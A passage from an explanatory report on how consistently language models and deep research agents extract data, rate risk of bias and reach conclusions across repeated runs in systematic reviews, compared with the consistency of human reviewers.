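According to the paper's abstract, quotes matched between accounts for 46% of values, but the detailed counts suggest that 46% is the share that differed. Quotes matched for 200 values, differed for 248 and were missing from one or both runs for the other 88.

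Nobody reran the extraction from the same account, so the differences between accounts may be ordinary variation between runs. About 11% of values differed between accounts even without the algorithm update, so the update may explain only about half of the 23% that differed after it. Both percentages would probably have been higher if the team had kept the 20 fields for which it never found a reliable prompt.

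### The same value from a different passage

Suppose two runs both return 12 minutes for trial B in the melatonin review, but one quotes the abstract and the other quotes a table of results after four weeks. The quotes support each other if the abstract also describes week four. If it describes week one instead, the trial happened to find the same effect at both times, and only one quote supports the entry the protocol asked for.

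A second team can rerun the tool and get the same value without learning where the first team's value came from, unless the first team saved its quotes with the table. Someone checking the table also needs to open the paper, because a quote alone may not show which week or patient group it refers to.

The low agreement on quotes may overstate the problem. Two quotes can differ because one run copied an extra sentence, or because a paper states its sample size in both the abstract and the methods. Lagisz and colleagues don't report how many of the differing quotes supported the extracted value equally well.

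The algorithm change also made the table easier to check in one respect, because the number of values without a supporting quote fell from 72 in the original run to two.

### When a changed value is a correction

Lagisz and colleagues compared the values that changed with data that people had extracted for the original reviews.

| Change from the original run | From another account | After the algorithm change |
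|---|---|---|
| Different wording, same meaning | 15 | 28 |
| Correct to incorrect | 19 | 60 |
| Incorrect to correct | 10 | 26 |
| Incorrect both times, in different ways | 6 | 8 |

The remaining differences involved missing values. After the algorithm change, 26 wrong values became right, so treating every change as a new error would have discarded those corrections. But more than twice as many correct values became wrong. Overall accuracy fell from 86.6% to 82.1%, a somewhat smaller drop than the table implies, even though Elicit had described the new default as its most reliable.

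The paper reports that this fall was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.053). That test treats the two runs as separate samples, although both covered the same papers and fields. A paired test, which compares the 60 values that became wrong with the 26 that became right, gives a p-value below 0.001 if the values changed independently. The changes may not have been independent, because one misread prompt can affect all eight papers in a set.

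Agreement between runs was also a poor guide to which values were right. The original run contained about 72 errors. When the team used other accounts, ten of these became correct and six changed to a different wrong answer. The other 56 or so stayed the same or were missing, so comparing the two runs would have revealed fewer than a quarter of the errors.

While investigating mismatches, the team also found and corrected eight errors in the human data, less than 1% of the values. Errors are probably more common in reviews whose data are checked less carefully. *How Often Do Large Language Models Agree with Each Other* cites an earlier examination of 201 reviews of side effects, in which 66.8% of the meta-analyses contained at least one extraction error. So when an AI run disagrees with a published table, the table may be wrong, though in this case it was usually right. Two people independently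 extracted 208 values and disagreed on four, while Elicit's answer differed from the agreed answer on 22.

### Numbers that appear once and numbers that appear often

The Elicit study left out the numbers that reviewers use to calculate effect sizes, because these often appear in tables or graphs that the team's version of Elicit couldn't read. In *Performance of large language models and prompt engineering strategies for data extraction*, Oami, Okada and colleagues (2026) included outcome data. They gave three models 36 studies on the treatment of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, and repeated the extraction twice. Each session covered 504 background entries, such as study design and patient characteristics, and 208 outcome entries, such as deaths.

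| Model | Background: sessions agree | Background: no error | Outcomes: sessions agree | Outcomes: no error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 76% | 82% | 45% | 64% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 90% | 92% | 66% | 81% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 91% | 90% | 57% | 28% |

The paper doesn't specify whether "agree" means that all three sessions matched. If that is what it means, any two GPT-4o sessions agreed on between 45% and 63% of outcome entries, depending on how often two of the three matched. The team used 2024 models through their websites without controlling the temperature, so newer models may well do better. The gap between background and outcome entries is more likely to persist than the exact percentages.

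Part of that gap comes from the grading. A background description counted as free of error if it contained roughly 80% of the right information, but an outcome figure had to be exact. Omissions made up between 73% and 93% of each model's outcome errors, so a number of deaths could be in the table after one session and missing after the next. Omissions can also repeat across sessions, since Gemini's sessions agreed on 57% of outcome entries although only 28% were free of error.

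Oami and colleagues also found that telling the models in the prompt to think step by step made little difference to accuracy. Asking them to find and fix problems in their own answers raised Gemini's share of error-free outcome entries from 28% to 63%, but in the first session it increased outcome errors from 77 to 91 for GPT-4o and from 31 to 47 for Claude.

Extracted numbers were more stable in *Exploring the Use of a Large Language Model for Data Extraction* (Schmidt, Hair and colleagues, 2024), which ran GPT-4 twice at temperature zero on 30 abstracts in December 2023. All the numbers and yes-or-no answers matched. Of the text answers, 69% were identical, 23% differed slightly and 7% differed in substance. The numbers came from only two fields, how many participants and how many treatment groups a study had, with 40 answers between them. With no changes in 40 answers, the true rate of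 change could still be as high as about 7%, but that is far below the rate in the sepsis study.

An abstract usually gives the number of participants once, but a full report of a sepsis trial may give deaths after 28 days and after 90 days, for everyone randomised and for those who completed treatment. A model can copy one of these figures accurately and still have picked the wrong one. This suggests that a data field is least repeatable when a paper contains several plausible answers and the prompt doesn't specify which one to use.

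Free text also changes often, but usually in ways that matter less. In *Stability of a Large Language Model for Data Extraction*, a 2025 conference abstract, Shree, Farraia and colleagues had a model extract 29 fields with its "creativity" set to 0. When one user ran the prompts twice on the same day, between 80% and 100% of the fields matched. When users in India and the Netherlands each ran them on the same day, the range was 66% to 96%. Agreement between the users' outputs on study design was as low as 50%, but accuracy barely changed because the model had worded the same information differently, whereas when numbers differed, at least one was wrong.

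Shree and colleagues had earlier noticed that answers changed from day to day, but this test can't measure that because it only compared answers from the same day. It is also unclear why a different user should matter if the prompts, papers and settings were the same. The second user may have reached a different server or version of the model, or the difference may be due to chance.

### One model that failed on the easy fields

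Tan, D'Souza and Auer (2026), in *Diagnosing the Limits of Large Language Models for Structured Scientific Evidence Extraction*, found a case in which simple items were not the most stable, so difficulty alone does not determine repeatability. They gave five models 52 papers from five fields of research and asked for items of increasing complexity. The simplest were single facts, such as the country or sample size. Harder requests linked several facts, for example two variables, the statistical method and the size of the association between the variables.

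The team ran four open-weight models three times each at temperature zero on its own machines, and GPT-5.4 only once because of the cost. It scored each run with F1, which is like F2 but gives precision and recall equal weight. For most combinations of model and task, F1's standard deviation between runs was below three percentage points.

MiniMax-M2.5 was far less stable. When it received all the papers on a subject in one prompt, its scores had a standard deviation of 18.4 points for single facts about a study and 31.8 points for linked facts, such as a population and its sample size. On one of the harder tasks, listing the variables and associations needed for a later calculation, the standard deviation was only 0.6 points. Its average scores on the first two tasks were 67 and 40, which ranked fourth among the five models on each task.

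One bad run could explain much of this, since two runs scoring about 59 and one scoring about 4 would give an average of 40 and a standard deviation of about 32. Tan and colleagues suggest that the model may behave erratically when it has to produce certain output formats. If so, the three runs may be a poor measure of how well it reads a sample size. A review team would still have to notice the failure and run the extraction again.

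Giving MiniMax one paper at a time reduced the standard deviations to 6.1 and 18.3 points, but its average score for single facts fell from 67 to 43.

### Five ratings of the same study

In a risk-of-bias rating, the model has to judge the facts as well as find them. Adam, Agai and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Large Language Model Risk of Bias Assessment for Studies in Environmental Health*, using 128 studies of PFAS (long-lasting industrial chemicals) and human health. (They are a different team from the Adam and colleagues who compared 515 screening prompts.) The test covered eight domains, or possible sources of bias, from the Navigation Guide, a rating tool for environmental research. Each domain gets a rating of "low", "probably low", "probably high" or "high", unless it doesn't apply.

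Two people selected the relevant passages from each paper. GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 then rated each domain five times, using those passages and the reviewers' guidance. The table shows how often all five ratings matched exactly, and how often they at least stayed on the same side of the scale, for example by varying only between "low" and "probably low".

| Domain | GPT-5 mini: exact | Gemini 3: exact | GPT-5 mini: same side | Gemini 3: same side |
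|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection bias | 32% | 42% | 71% | 86% |
| Blinding | 87% | 43% | 98% | 100% |
| Exposure assessment | 64% | 58% | 97% | 98% |
| Outcome assessment | 83% | 80% | 85% | 100% |
| Confounding | 52% | 61% | 91% | 93% |
| Incomplete outcome data | 47% | 57% | 79% | 88% |
| Selective outcome reporting | 44% | 52% | 94% | 100% |
| Conflict of interest | 90% | 96% | 94% | 98% |
| All domains | 62% | 59% | 90% | 95% |

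GPT-5 mini gave the same rating in all five runs for 632 of 1,019 cases. At least one rating differed in the other 38%, so two runs disagreed, on average, on at least 15% of ratings.

Much of this instability comes from the number of levels on the scale. When the four levels were merged into two, GPT-5 mini's five runs agreed 90% of the time. In the EasySLR screening test, five runs of the same model made the same keep-or-reject decision on 90% to 91% of records. The tasks and papers were different, so the similarity may be a coincidence, but these results don't suggest that the model is less repeatable at judging bias than at screening when both have two possible answers.

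How serious a change is depends on the domain. For selective outcome reporting, 72 of GPT-5 mini's 128 sets of ratings varied, but only eight of them changed sides. For outcome assessment, 22 sets varied and 19 of those changed sides. A team that checked only exact agreement would consider outcome assessment much safer, even though more than twice as many of its sets changed sides.

Two features of the study probably made the ratings look more repeatable than they would be in practice. Human reviewers had rated 924 of 1,007 cases "low" and none "high", so the test included few seriously flawed studies. People had also chosen the passages, so differences in finding the evidence couldn't affect the ratings. Adam and colleagues also had the models find their own passages in the full papers, but they don't report how repeatable those ratings were.

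The five runs could also agree with each other and still differ from the reviewers. GPT-5 mini's initial ratings matched the human consensus exactly in 64.5% of cases and were stricter in most of the rest. Using the most common of its five ratings instead made almost no difference.

### Rating randomised trials again

In *Large language models for risk-of-bias assessment in randomised clinical trials* (2026), Nyrhi, Ponkilainen and colleagues had four models rate 200 trials in early 2025. The models rated half the trials with RoB 1, Cochrane's older tool, and the other half with its replacement, RoB 2. A second author then repeated the ratings in new sessions from a different account. The table gives Cohen's kappa for each model's agreement with itself and with published human ratings.

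| Model | RoB 1: itself | RoB 1: humans | RoB 2: itself | RoB 2: humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT o3 | 0.65 | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.06 |
| DeepSeek v3 | 0.55 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| Grok 3 | 0.71 | 0.28 | 0.52 | 0.09 |
| Gemini Flash 2.0 | 0.47 | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.13 |

Every model's repeat ratings matched each other more closely than they matched the human reviewers' ratings. Grok 3 was the most repeatable on RoB 1 but had almost the lowest agreement with the reviewers. The confidence intervals are wide, so the order of the models is uncertain. Repeat ratings agreed less on RoB 2, but the tool may not be the cause, because the RoB 1 and RoB 2 sets contained different trials and kappa depends on how common each rating is.

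A smaller study got more repeatable ratings with RoB 2. Lai, Lin and Liu (2026) rewrote the tool's official decision trees as explicit rules in the prompt for *Evaluating the Accuracy of Large Language Models in Risk-of-Bias Assessment*. They had OpenAI's o3-mini-high rate 29 trials twice, in a new conversation each time, and compared the ratings with Cochrane's. The number of changed ratings in this table is calculated from their agreement figures.

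| RoB 2 domain | Ratings changed, of 29 | Kappa between runs | Accuracy, run 1 | Accuracy, run 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomisation | 2 | 0.86 | 62% | 62% |
| Deviations from the intended treatment | 6 | 0.39 | 69% | 83% |
| Missing outcome data | 5 | 0.56 | 79% | 76% |
| Measurement of the outcome | 1 | 0.84 | 86% | 90% |
| Selection of the reported result | 2 | 0.85 | 69% | 69% |

Overall, 89% of ratings stayed the same, and 17 of the 29 trials had identical ratings in every domain. The explicit rules may have helped, but Lai and colleagues also made agreement easier by combining "some concerns" and "high" into one category, so changes between those two ratings didn't count. Nyrhi and colleagues did count such changes.

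For deviations from the intended treatment, five of the six changes brought the rating into line with Cochrane's. At least one of these only looked like an improvement, because Cochrane's published ratings for that trial contained an apparent typing error. After the researchers corrected the error, the rating went from right in run 1 to wrong in run 2.

The largest difference between two sets of ratings comes from a 2025 letter, *Variability and Advancements in ChatGPT Risk of Bias Assessments*, in which Descamps, Resche‐Rigon and colleagues repeated an earlier test of GPT-4o on the same 100 trials. GPT-4o's agreement with the published human ratings fell from 80% in the original test to 42% in the repeat for randomisation, and from 85% to 39% for measurement of the outcome. Random variation is unlikely to be the main cause.

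Descamps and colleagues attribute the gap to "intrinsic fluctuations" in the model's answers. But random changes would raise agreement with the human ratings for some trials and lower it for others, and agreement fell in all five domains. The letter also describes the model used in the repeat as an updated version of GPT-4o in one place and as the same model in another. When the team supplied the papers to GPT-4o through a specialised tool, agreement on randomisation was 73%, which suggests that the way a model receives the text can greatly affect its ratings. DeepDocs, which makes the tool, is one of the listed author affiliations.

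The letter contains a cleaner but much smaller test. Five trials had mistakenly appeared twice in the original set, and GPT-4o had given the duplicates different ratings. For selection of the reported result, it rated one trial "low" once and "some concerns" the other time.

### Do judgements vary more than facts?

Quality ratings may vary more between runs than extracted data because they take more steps. If a paper gives its sample size once, the model assigns nearly all its probability to that number. To rate a study, the model has to judge which details matter, how to treat missing ones, and where the result falls on a scale. If it assigns a 55% probability to "low" and 45% to "probably low", two runs will disagree about half the time, even if both describe the same strengths and weaknesses.

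Missing details seem to cause many of the problems with quality ratings. In the PFAS study, GPT-5 mini often gave a worse rating when a paper didn't mention something, while human reviewers tended to assume that the researchers had done it properly. Of 54 small disagreements with the reviewers about selective outcome reporting, 52 arose because the paper mentioned no protocol written in advance. Adam and colleagues warn that the model's stated reasons may not show how it reached its ratings. Still, selective outcome reporting was also one of the least repeatable domains, as one would expect if the model had no firm rule for a missing protocol.

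Conflict of interest also fits the explanation. It was the most repeatable domain for both models, and a paper usually states who paid for it. Selection bias, which depends on how well the participants represent a wider population, was the least repeatable.

The need for judgement explains the ratings for blinding less well. This domain covers whether people knew which group each participant belonged to and whether this could have affected the measurements. Both models had the same passages and guidance, yet GPT-5 mini gave the same rating all five times for 87% of studies, while Gemini 3 did so for only 43%. If the need for judgement made a domain unstable, it should have done so for both models. Gemini 3's ratings varied only between neighbouring labels and never moved from one side of the scale to the other. How often this happens depends on how clearly the model separates the labels,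 as well as on the domain.

The explanation also does not hold for some stated facts. Extracting the number of deaths from a sepsis trial requires no judgement of quality, but GPT-4o's sessions agreed on only 45% of outcome entries. MiniMax was inconsistent on countries and sample sizes. With explicit rules, o3-mini-high repeated 89% of its ratings, and Elicit repeated the same share of its extracted values when run from another account.

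Whether the paper and prompt allow more than one acceptable answer may predict variation better than whether the item is a fact or a judgement. Judgements often allow several answers, but so does the number of deaths when a results table reports four different counts. Review teams can reduce this variation by writing tighter rules. For example, a review protocol could require reviewers to extract deaths at 28 days among everyone randomised, or to rate a study with no registered protocol "probably low" for selective outcome reporting.

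Such rules can also make a model repeat the same mistake. With explicit rules for randomisation, o3-mini-high changed only two of 29 ratings between runs, but its ratings differed from Cochrane's on 11 trials in each run. Across both runs combined, this domain had more disagreements than any other. In about two-thirds of them, the model had found the same information as Cochrane's reviewers but drawn a different conclusion.

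## Do AI-written research reports reach the same findings from the same sources?

In the extraction and rating tests, people chose the papers and the model only read them. A deep research agent also chooses the papers, so two runs can differ in which papers the agent reads and in what it writes about them.

The agent first plans what it needs to find out. It then sends a search query, opens some of the results, takes notes, updates its tentative answer and decides what to search for next. When it has enough material or reaches a limit, it writes the report.

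Suppose two runs start from the melatonin question. The first searches for "melatonin night shift nurses" and opens a trial that also used bright light, so it searches for light therapy next. The second searches for "shift work sleep disorder treatment", opens a clinical guideline and then searches for drugs that keep people awake. Both first queries were sensible, but the runs now cover different treatments. If two runs that have matched so far have an 80% chance of choosing the same next query, only about a third of pairs will still match after five queries.

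### Ten reports from one prompt

Pykälä and Kaski (2026), in *Self-Consistency of Entity Sets and Citations in a Deep Research System*, sent Google's deep research agent the same open-ended cybersecurity question ten times in one day. The typical report had about 5,300 words, cited 79 web addresses and named 162 distinct entities, such as companies, hacking groups and security products.

Across the 45 pairs of reports, the median Jaccard similarity was 0.12 for entities and just over 0.01 for cited addresses. Two reports of typical length, each with 162 entities and 79 addresses, would therefore share about 35 entities and two addresses. Pykälä and Kaski also checked how often two reports named the same entity and cited the same address for it. The median pair had four such matches out of 678 entity-address combinations.

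New entities still appeared in the tenth report. For most types of entity, the running total rose almost in a straight line, which suggests that ten runs covered only part of what the agent might mention. The exceptions were hacking groups and geopolitical actors, which also had the highest overlap between reports. There are far fewer well-known hacking groups than security products, so the agent had fewer to choose from. A review question with only three eligible trials might likewise produce more overlap than an open question about cybersecurity.

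These figures come from one prompt, one system and one subject. Exact address matching treats the same article at two addresses as two sources. One LLM extracted the entities and another merged different names for the same thing, sometimes inconsistently, so two versions of an AI model, for example, might count as one entity or two. Pykälä and Kaski doubt that such errors explain the overall pattern, but they did not fully audit either step. They also could not tell whether the runs had found different pages or had found the same pages and used them differently.

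### How much variation comes from the search?

*DR Tulu* (2025), a paper about an open deep research model, includes a test of the search engine alone. The researchers sent 100 queries to Google twice and compared the top ten results.

| Time between searches | Results in both top tens | Results at the same rank | Same first result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 7.7 | 5.6 | 88% |
| One week | 6.0 | 2.9 | 77% |

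An agent that repeated its queries exactly could therefore still receive different pages. But even the lists from a week apart have a Jaccard similarity of about 0.43, far above the 0.01 for the addresses Google's agent cited on a single day. If the agent's search tool behaves like the ordinary search engine, its reports probably differed mostly because the runs sent different queries or chose different pages from the results.

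*DR Tulu* also reports a test in which GPT-4.1 answered 300 factual questions twice using search, and its final answers differed on 29.3% of them. The search results and the model's output could both vary between runs, so this figure combines both sources of variation.

*TaxoBench* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) tested searching and organising separately, using 72 expert surveys of LLM research that each sort their papers into a tree of categories. In one test, agents received only the topic and had to find and sort the papers, while in the other, models received the experts' papers and only had to sort them. The table shows the standard deviation across three runs, in percentage points.

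| Measure | Papers supplied | Agent searches |
|---|---|---|
| Match with the experts' category paths | 0.1–0.4 | 1.2–2.1 |
| Match with the experts' groupings | 1.3–2.1 | – |
| Share of the experts' papers found | – | 0.7–3.0 |

On the first measure, the average standard deviation was about seven times as large when the agent searched for papers as when the papers were supplied. The comparison is imperfect because the two tests used different systems and the category-path score had little room to vary in the supplied-papers test. The models scored 28% to 30% there, and putting every paper in one undivided list would score 27.5%. The grouping score varied more, so sorting a fixed set of papers was less repeatable than the first row suggests.

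These are also averages over 72 surveys, which can stay steady even if an agent finds different papers each time. OpenAI's o3 found about 18% of the experts' papers on average across three runs, so two typical runs could have found entirely different papers. A single run can also be a poor guide to an agent's average, as o3 found 21% in the paper's main results. In a later test, three newer agents found between 21% and 25%. Their F1 scores varied by less than one point between runs on 15 of the surveys, but that doesn't show whether they found the same papers each time.

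*DeepResearchGym* (2025) found a similar pattern when it replaced several report-writing systems' own search tools with a standard one. Average scores stayed about the same, but scores on individual questions often changed.

A change in search results can reverse a conclusion. In *Search Shapes Conclusions* (2026), an agent searched a fixed collection of documents that supported or opposed debatable claims, with the results ranked in two ways. The researchers compared the balance of evidence in the documents the agent selected with the balance in the whole collection, then tested a correction based on each document's chance of being selected. The correction reduced errors about whether the evidence was positive, neutral or negative by 18 percentage points, so the uncorrected estimates must have been wrong at least 18% of the time. The main analysis used only the first two documents from each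 run, and an agent that read more would probably make fewer of these errors.

### Variation inside the agent

In *Evaluating Stochasticity in Deep Research Agents*, Zhai, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2026) kept the search as stable as they could and measured the variation the agent added. They used a search service designed to return the same results for the same query and finished the experiment within 50 hours.

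To compare reports, they had an LLM split each one into single facts, which they call findings, and match those with the same meaning. If two reports contain a and b findings and share s of them, the difference between them is:

1 − s / √(a × b)

Zhai and colleagues measure how much the findings of two runs differ, then average this over all pairs of runs to get what they call total variance. For example, two reports with 20 findings each, five of which appear in both, differ by 0.75. Total variance is 0 when every run has the same findings and 1 when no two runs share any. They calculate it the same way for citations. For final answers, it is the proportion of pairs that disagree.

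The variance after each step combines what the agent carries forward from earlier steps with what the current step adds. To see which steps matter most, Zhai and colleagues ran an agent ten times on each of 20 questions, raising the temperature above zero in only one part of the process. With that part at temperature 1, the total variance of the findings averaged 0.86 when the randomness entered at the first step, 0.73 at the second and 0.60 at the third. Reasoning, in which the agent updates its picture of the answer, contributed more variance than writing queries or summarising pages.

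Across these experiments, total variance averaged 0.44 for citations and 0.76 for findings. Two reports of equal length would therefore share about 56% of their citations but only 24% of their findings. Zhai and colleagues conclude that reading and reasoning add much of the variation. But the figure for findings includes differences in selection as well as disagreements, because two reports can pick different facts from the same web page without contradicting each other.

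Pykälä and Kaski found the opposite, with more overlap in entities than in citations. Their agent wrote long reports on an open question and could cite any of a huge number of pages. Zhai and colleagues asked questions with a definite answer, which fewer pages are likely to contain. Two reports are also more likely to mention the same name than to state the same complete fact.

Zhai and colleagues then tested two ways to reduce the variation, using a larger model and 20 harder questions. In the first, the agent had to write its notes and reasoning in a fixed format, with headings such as "established facts" and "open questions". In the second, it drafted several sets of queries at the early steps and used only the queries that appeared in every set. If no query did, it used the first set.

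| Method | Pairs with different answers | Total variance of findings | Total variance of citations | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 62% | 0.83 | 0.62 | 24% |
| Fixed format | 44% | 0.68 | 0.56 | 36% |
| Shared queries | 50% | 0.74 | 0.61 | 32% |
| Both | 38% | 0.61 | 0.43 | 36% |

Together, the methods cut the average of the three variance measures from 0.69 to 0.47, about a third. The "22%" in the paper's abstract is the drop in percentage points. Accuracy also rose, though 20 questions are too few to show how large the gain would be elsewhere. Even with both methods, more than a third of pairs gave different answers.

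Setting the temperature to zero didn't make answers more consistent in this second experiment, which used a model on a shared commercial server. Answers differed in 70% of pairs at temperature zero and 62% at temperature 1. Changes in batch size could explain why answers still differed at temperature zero.

### Do summaries of fixed papers reach the same conclusion?

If a team supplies the papers, differences between summaries can't come from the search. Two summaries may still reach conclusions that differ in direction or certainty, which matters far more than differences in wording.

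In *This Treatment Works, Right?*, Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave eight models the abstracts of trials from Cochrane reviews and asked the kinds of questions patients ask, such as "Does X work for Y?" Another LLM classified the direction of the effect reported in each answer as higher, lower, no different or uncertain.

When a model answered the same question twice, the two answers agreed on direction about 76% of the time. Agreement fell to 72% when the second question was "Does X not work for Y?", so most of the disagreement occurred even without a change in the question. The gap was wider in conversations where the user kept pushing one view, with 78% agreement when the framing was the same and 71% when the framings were opposite.

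The 24% disagreement rate probably overestimates the disagreement to expect in a careful review. The eight models included some small ones, and some questions, such as whether a treatment was worth the money, may have had no clear answer in the abstracts. Random errors by the judge would also have raised the rate. A change from "no different" to "uncertain" counted as much as one from "higher" to "lower".

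Comparing the text of the answers would not have revealed the effect of framing. For every model, answers to oppositely framed questions were on average at most 0.03 less similar in meaning, measured with embeddings, than answers to the same question repeated.

In *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash*, Dalla Pria, Nelson and Ivanek (2026) asked each model 15 questions about bird flu 30 times and found average similarities of 0.93 to 0.97. This is limited evidence that AI-written reports reach the same findings from the same sources, because the similarity scale doesn't test whether two answers reach the same conclusion and the models had no fixed set of papers to summarise. The scale also gives 0.5, not 0, to texts whose embeddings have nothing in common.

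GPT-5 scored higher when Dalla Pria and colleagues reworded the questions than when they repeated them exactly. This may be because they compared individual answers for the repeated questions but averages of 30 answers for the reworded ones, and averaging removes much of the random variation.

Conclusions can also vary when the evidence is data rather than papers. Qwen3-32B was the least consistent model in the stock-return test from *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability*. Its three runs on identical data all agreed on 45% of samples in one condition and 15% in another, compared with an expected 25% for three coin tosses.

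There is less evidence on whether certainty stays the same. "Melatonin lengthens sleep" and "melatonin may lengthen sleep" have the same direction, so the test by Yun and colleagues could count them as a match. *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (Polzak, Lozano and colleagues, 2025) included certainty, but compared models with Cochrane reviews instead of comparing repeated runs. The 24 models were given the studies behind 284 conclusions and could answer "uncertain effect" or "insufficient data". The best model matched about 62%. The models tended to be overconfident and gave too much weight to weak studies.

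AI summaries can consistently overstate research findings. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025) examined nearly 5,000 summaries and found that those from most models contained broader claims than the original texts. For example, a summary might turn "melatonin helped the nurses in this trial" into "melatonin helps shift workers". This persisted across several tests, even when the prompt included an instruction to be accurate.

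### When different citations support the same finding

Two reports that cite different web addresses may still rely on the same evidence. One might cite the journal's page for trial A and the other its PubMed record. They might cite two papers about trial A, such as the main paper and a later follow-up. Or one might cite trial A and the other trial C, which independently found that melatonin lengthened sleep. The two reports together offer more evidence than either alone only in the last case. Exact address matching counts all three cases as disagreement.

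To tell these cases apart, a team could replace each web address with the paper's DOI and any trial registration number. It could then list the direction, size and certainty of each report's main claims, and have a person check whether the cited passages support them. If both reports include the claim that melatonin probably adds about 15 minutes of sleep, and the citations in each support it, the finding is the same even though the sources differ.

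The team could also test whether the choice of papers matters by saving the papers from both runs, giving each set to the same model several times with the same prompt, and comparing the conclusions. If the conclusions agree within each set but differ between the two, the choice of papers changed the finding. If they differ as often within a set as between sets, the test gives no evidence that the choice matters.

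## Are human reviewers more consistent, and when does variation change a conclusion?

Human teams also get different results when they repeat a published review. In *Evaluation of the replicability of systematic reviews with meta-analyses*, Hamilton, McKenzie and colleagues (2026) repeated parts of ten reviews of health interventions. These should have been easier to repeat than most, because the team started with 300 reviews from November 2020 and kept only those that reported their searches in full, gave the data for each study and pooled no more than ten studies in their first meta-analysis.

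### Repeating human searches and decisions

Two information specialists, each with more than 25 years' experience, separately reran the searches with the original date limits. The original reviewers had reported record counts for 43 searches. The first specialist's count differed from theirs by more than 10% on 25 of these, and the second's on 21. The two specialists' counts also differed from each other by more than 10% on 14 of 45 searches, although both worked from the same published text. Likely causes included syntax errors, unreported limits and differences between platforms that offer the same database.

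*Systematic review search strategies are poorly reported and not reproducible* covers a more ordinary sample of 100 reviews, which included 453 searches. The researchers reproduced only 47 searches (about 10%) to within 10% of the original count, mostly because missing information meant they could compare counts for just 88. Among those 88, 53% came within 10%, while six differed by more than 1,000%. Authors had fully reported the search strategy for only 29% of all the searches, so a team that saves an LLM-written query in full makes its search easier to repeat than most of these.

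Human decisions about full papers were more consistent. Two other members of Hamilton's team screened 185 papers and agreed with the original reviewers on 172, with a kappa of 0.82. They had more trouble with data extraction, where 19 of 46 results differed for reasons other than software. For eight of those, the original review hadn't specified which of several results to use. Leaving that unspecified also seems to make LLM extraction less repeatable.

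### Two people and one model

In the gaze review, the review lead and the team of four assistants agreed on 72.8% of the 1,131 records, while GPT-5.4 agreed with itself on 91.7%. The human figure compares different reviewers, one of whom knew the subject far better than the others, while the model's figure compares one system with itself. The difference therefore doesn't show that the model is more consistent than a person.

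Agreement between two different models is a closer match for the human figure. Figalová and colleagues report counts from which we can calculate both this agreement and how often a disagreement would have drawn attention to a missed paper.

| Pair | Agreement | Records kept by either | Eligible papers missed by at least one | Of these, kept by the other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review lead and assistants | 72.8% | 647 | 104 | 98 (94%) |
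| Review lead and GPT-5.4 | 71.2% | 648 | 100 | 91 (91%) |
| GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 | 61.7% | 820 | 106 | 85 (80%) |
| GPT-5.4 and its repeat | 91.7% | 548 | 69 | 29 (42%) |

GPT-5.4 agreed with the lead about as often as the assistants did. The two models agreed with each other less often than the two sets of human screeners did. The closest human comparison for the 91.7% would be the lead screening all the records twice, which the study didn't do.

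The last column shows why high agreement can be unhelpful. The lead and the assistants disagreed on 308 records, but between them they found 310 of the 316 known eligible papers. The two GPT-5.4 runs disagreed on only 94 records and together found 276 of those papers, because they tended to miss the same ones. The human pair also left 99 more records to read in full than the GPT-5.4 runs did.

The incomplete list of eligible papers somewhat favours the human screeners. A paper that both screeners missed is on the list only if a model kept it, so they probably missed more than six of the same papers. The review lead also made the final eligibility decisions, which may have favoured papers the lead had already kept.

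Agreement of 72.8% is not unusual for a topic that is hard to define. In *Measures of fidelity of delivery*, a review of ways to check whether health programmes are delivered as intended, two people agreed on 68% of abstracts, with a kappa of 0.36. Human reviewers in the gaze review had a kappa of 0.45. Reviews of randomised trials report much higher kappas. *Inter-reviewer reliability of human literature reviewing* (Hanegraaf, Wondimu and colleagues, 2024) found averages of 0.82 for abstracts, 0.77 for full papers and 0.88 for data extraction. Each average comes from only 12 to 16 reviews, and teams with poor agreement may be less likely to report it.

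### When the same person judges twice

Tests in which one person repeats the same work are the fairest comparison for repeated AI runs. In one of the more detailed examples, *Measuring test-retest reliability (TRR) of AMSTAR provides moderate to perfect agreement* (Bühn, Ober and colleagues, 2021), seven experienced raters scored 16 systematic reviews with AMSTAR, an 11-item quality checklist, and then rescored them about two years later.

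Of the 112 total scores, 73 (65%) changed, 35 of them by two points or more. The paper's abstract wrongly gives 65% as the share that changed by at least two points. In 29 cases the change moved a review into a different quality category, 14 up and 15 down, so the raters hadn't simply become stricter or more lenient overall.

Total scores can change often even when most individual answers stay the same. If each of 11 answers had an independent 10% chance of changing, only 31% of assessments would have no changes. Two years is also a long gap, and a revised checklist came out in the meantime, so some raters may have changed how they understood the questions.

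A short gap has the opposite problem, because people may remember their first answers. In *The physical activity paradox and all-cause mortality*, one reviewer rated the risk of bias in 22 studies twice, two weeks apart, and none of the ratings changed (kappa 1.00). The paper notes that this is no substitute for agreement between independent raters. Even if memory played no part, finding no changes in 22 studies is compatible with a true rate of change of up to about 13%. A model in a new conversation with its memory switched off has no access to its earlier ratings, though its provider may have updated it in the meantime.

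There is less evidence on screening. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a reviewer who screened 37 records as a check rejected three papers they had earlier included. The team had not kept its original decision on each record, so it could not calculate a full rate of agreement. In research on search engines, Sanderson, Scholer and Turpin similarly note in *Relatively Relevant* that people who judge whether documents match a search request can be inconsistent with themselves as well as with each other.

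These tests show that people don't repeat their own judgements perfectly, but they don't show whether people or models are more consistent. Comparing the two would require both to judge the same items twice under the same rules.

### What should AI be compared with?

One view is that AI tools should be judged against human reviewers' performance. Tahmasebi, Eisele-Metzger and Gartlehner (2026), in *Faster yet Reliable Systematic Reviews with AI*, cite research suggesting that about 15% of extracted data items in systematic reviews contain errors, most of them minor. They also describe CESAR, a Cochrane project that will compare several AI tools with a shared control group and add or drop tools as results come in. In a randomised trial with 280 participants, people screening abstracts alone missed 13% of relevant studies (*Single-reviewer abstract screening missed 13 percent of relevant studies*).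 If a team would otherwise have one person screen the records, a tool that misses 10% of relevant studies could be an improvement.

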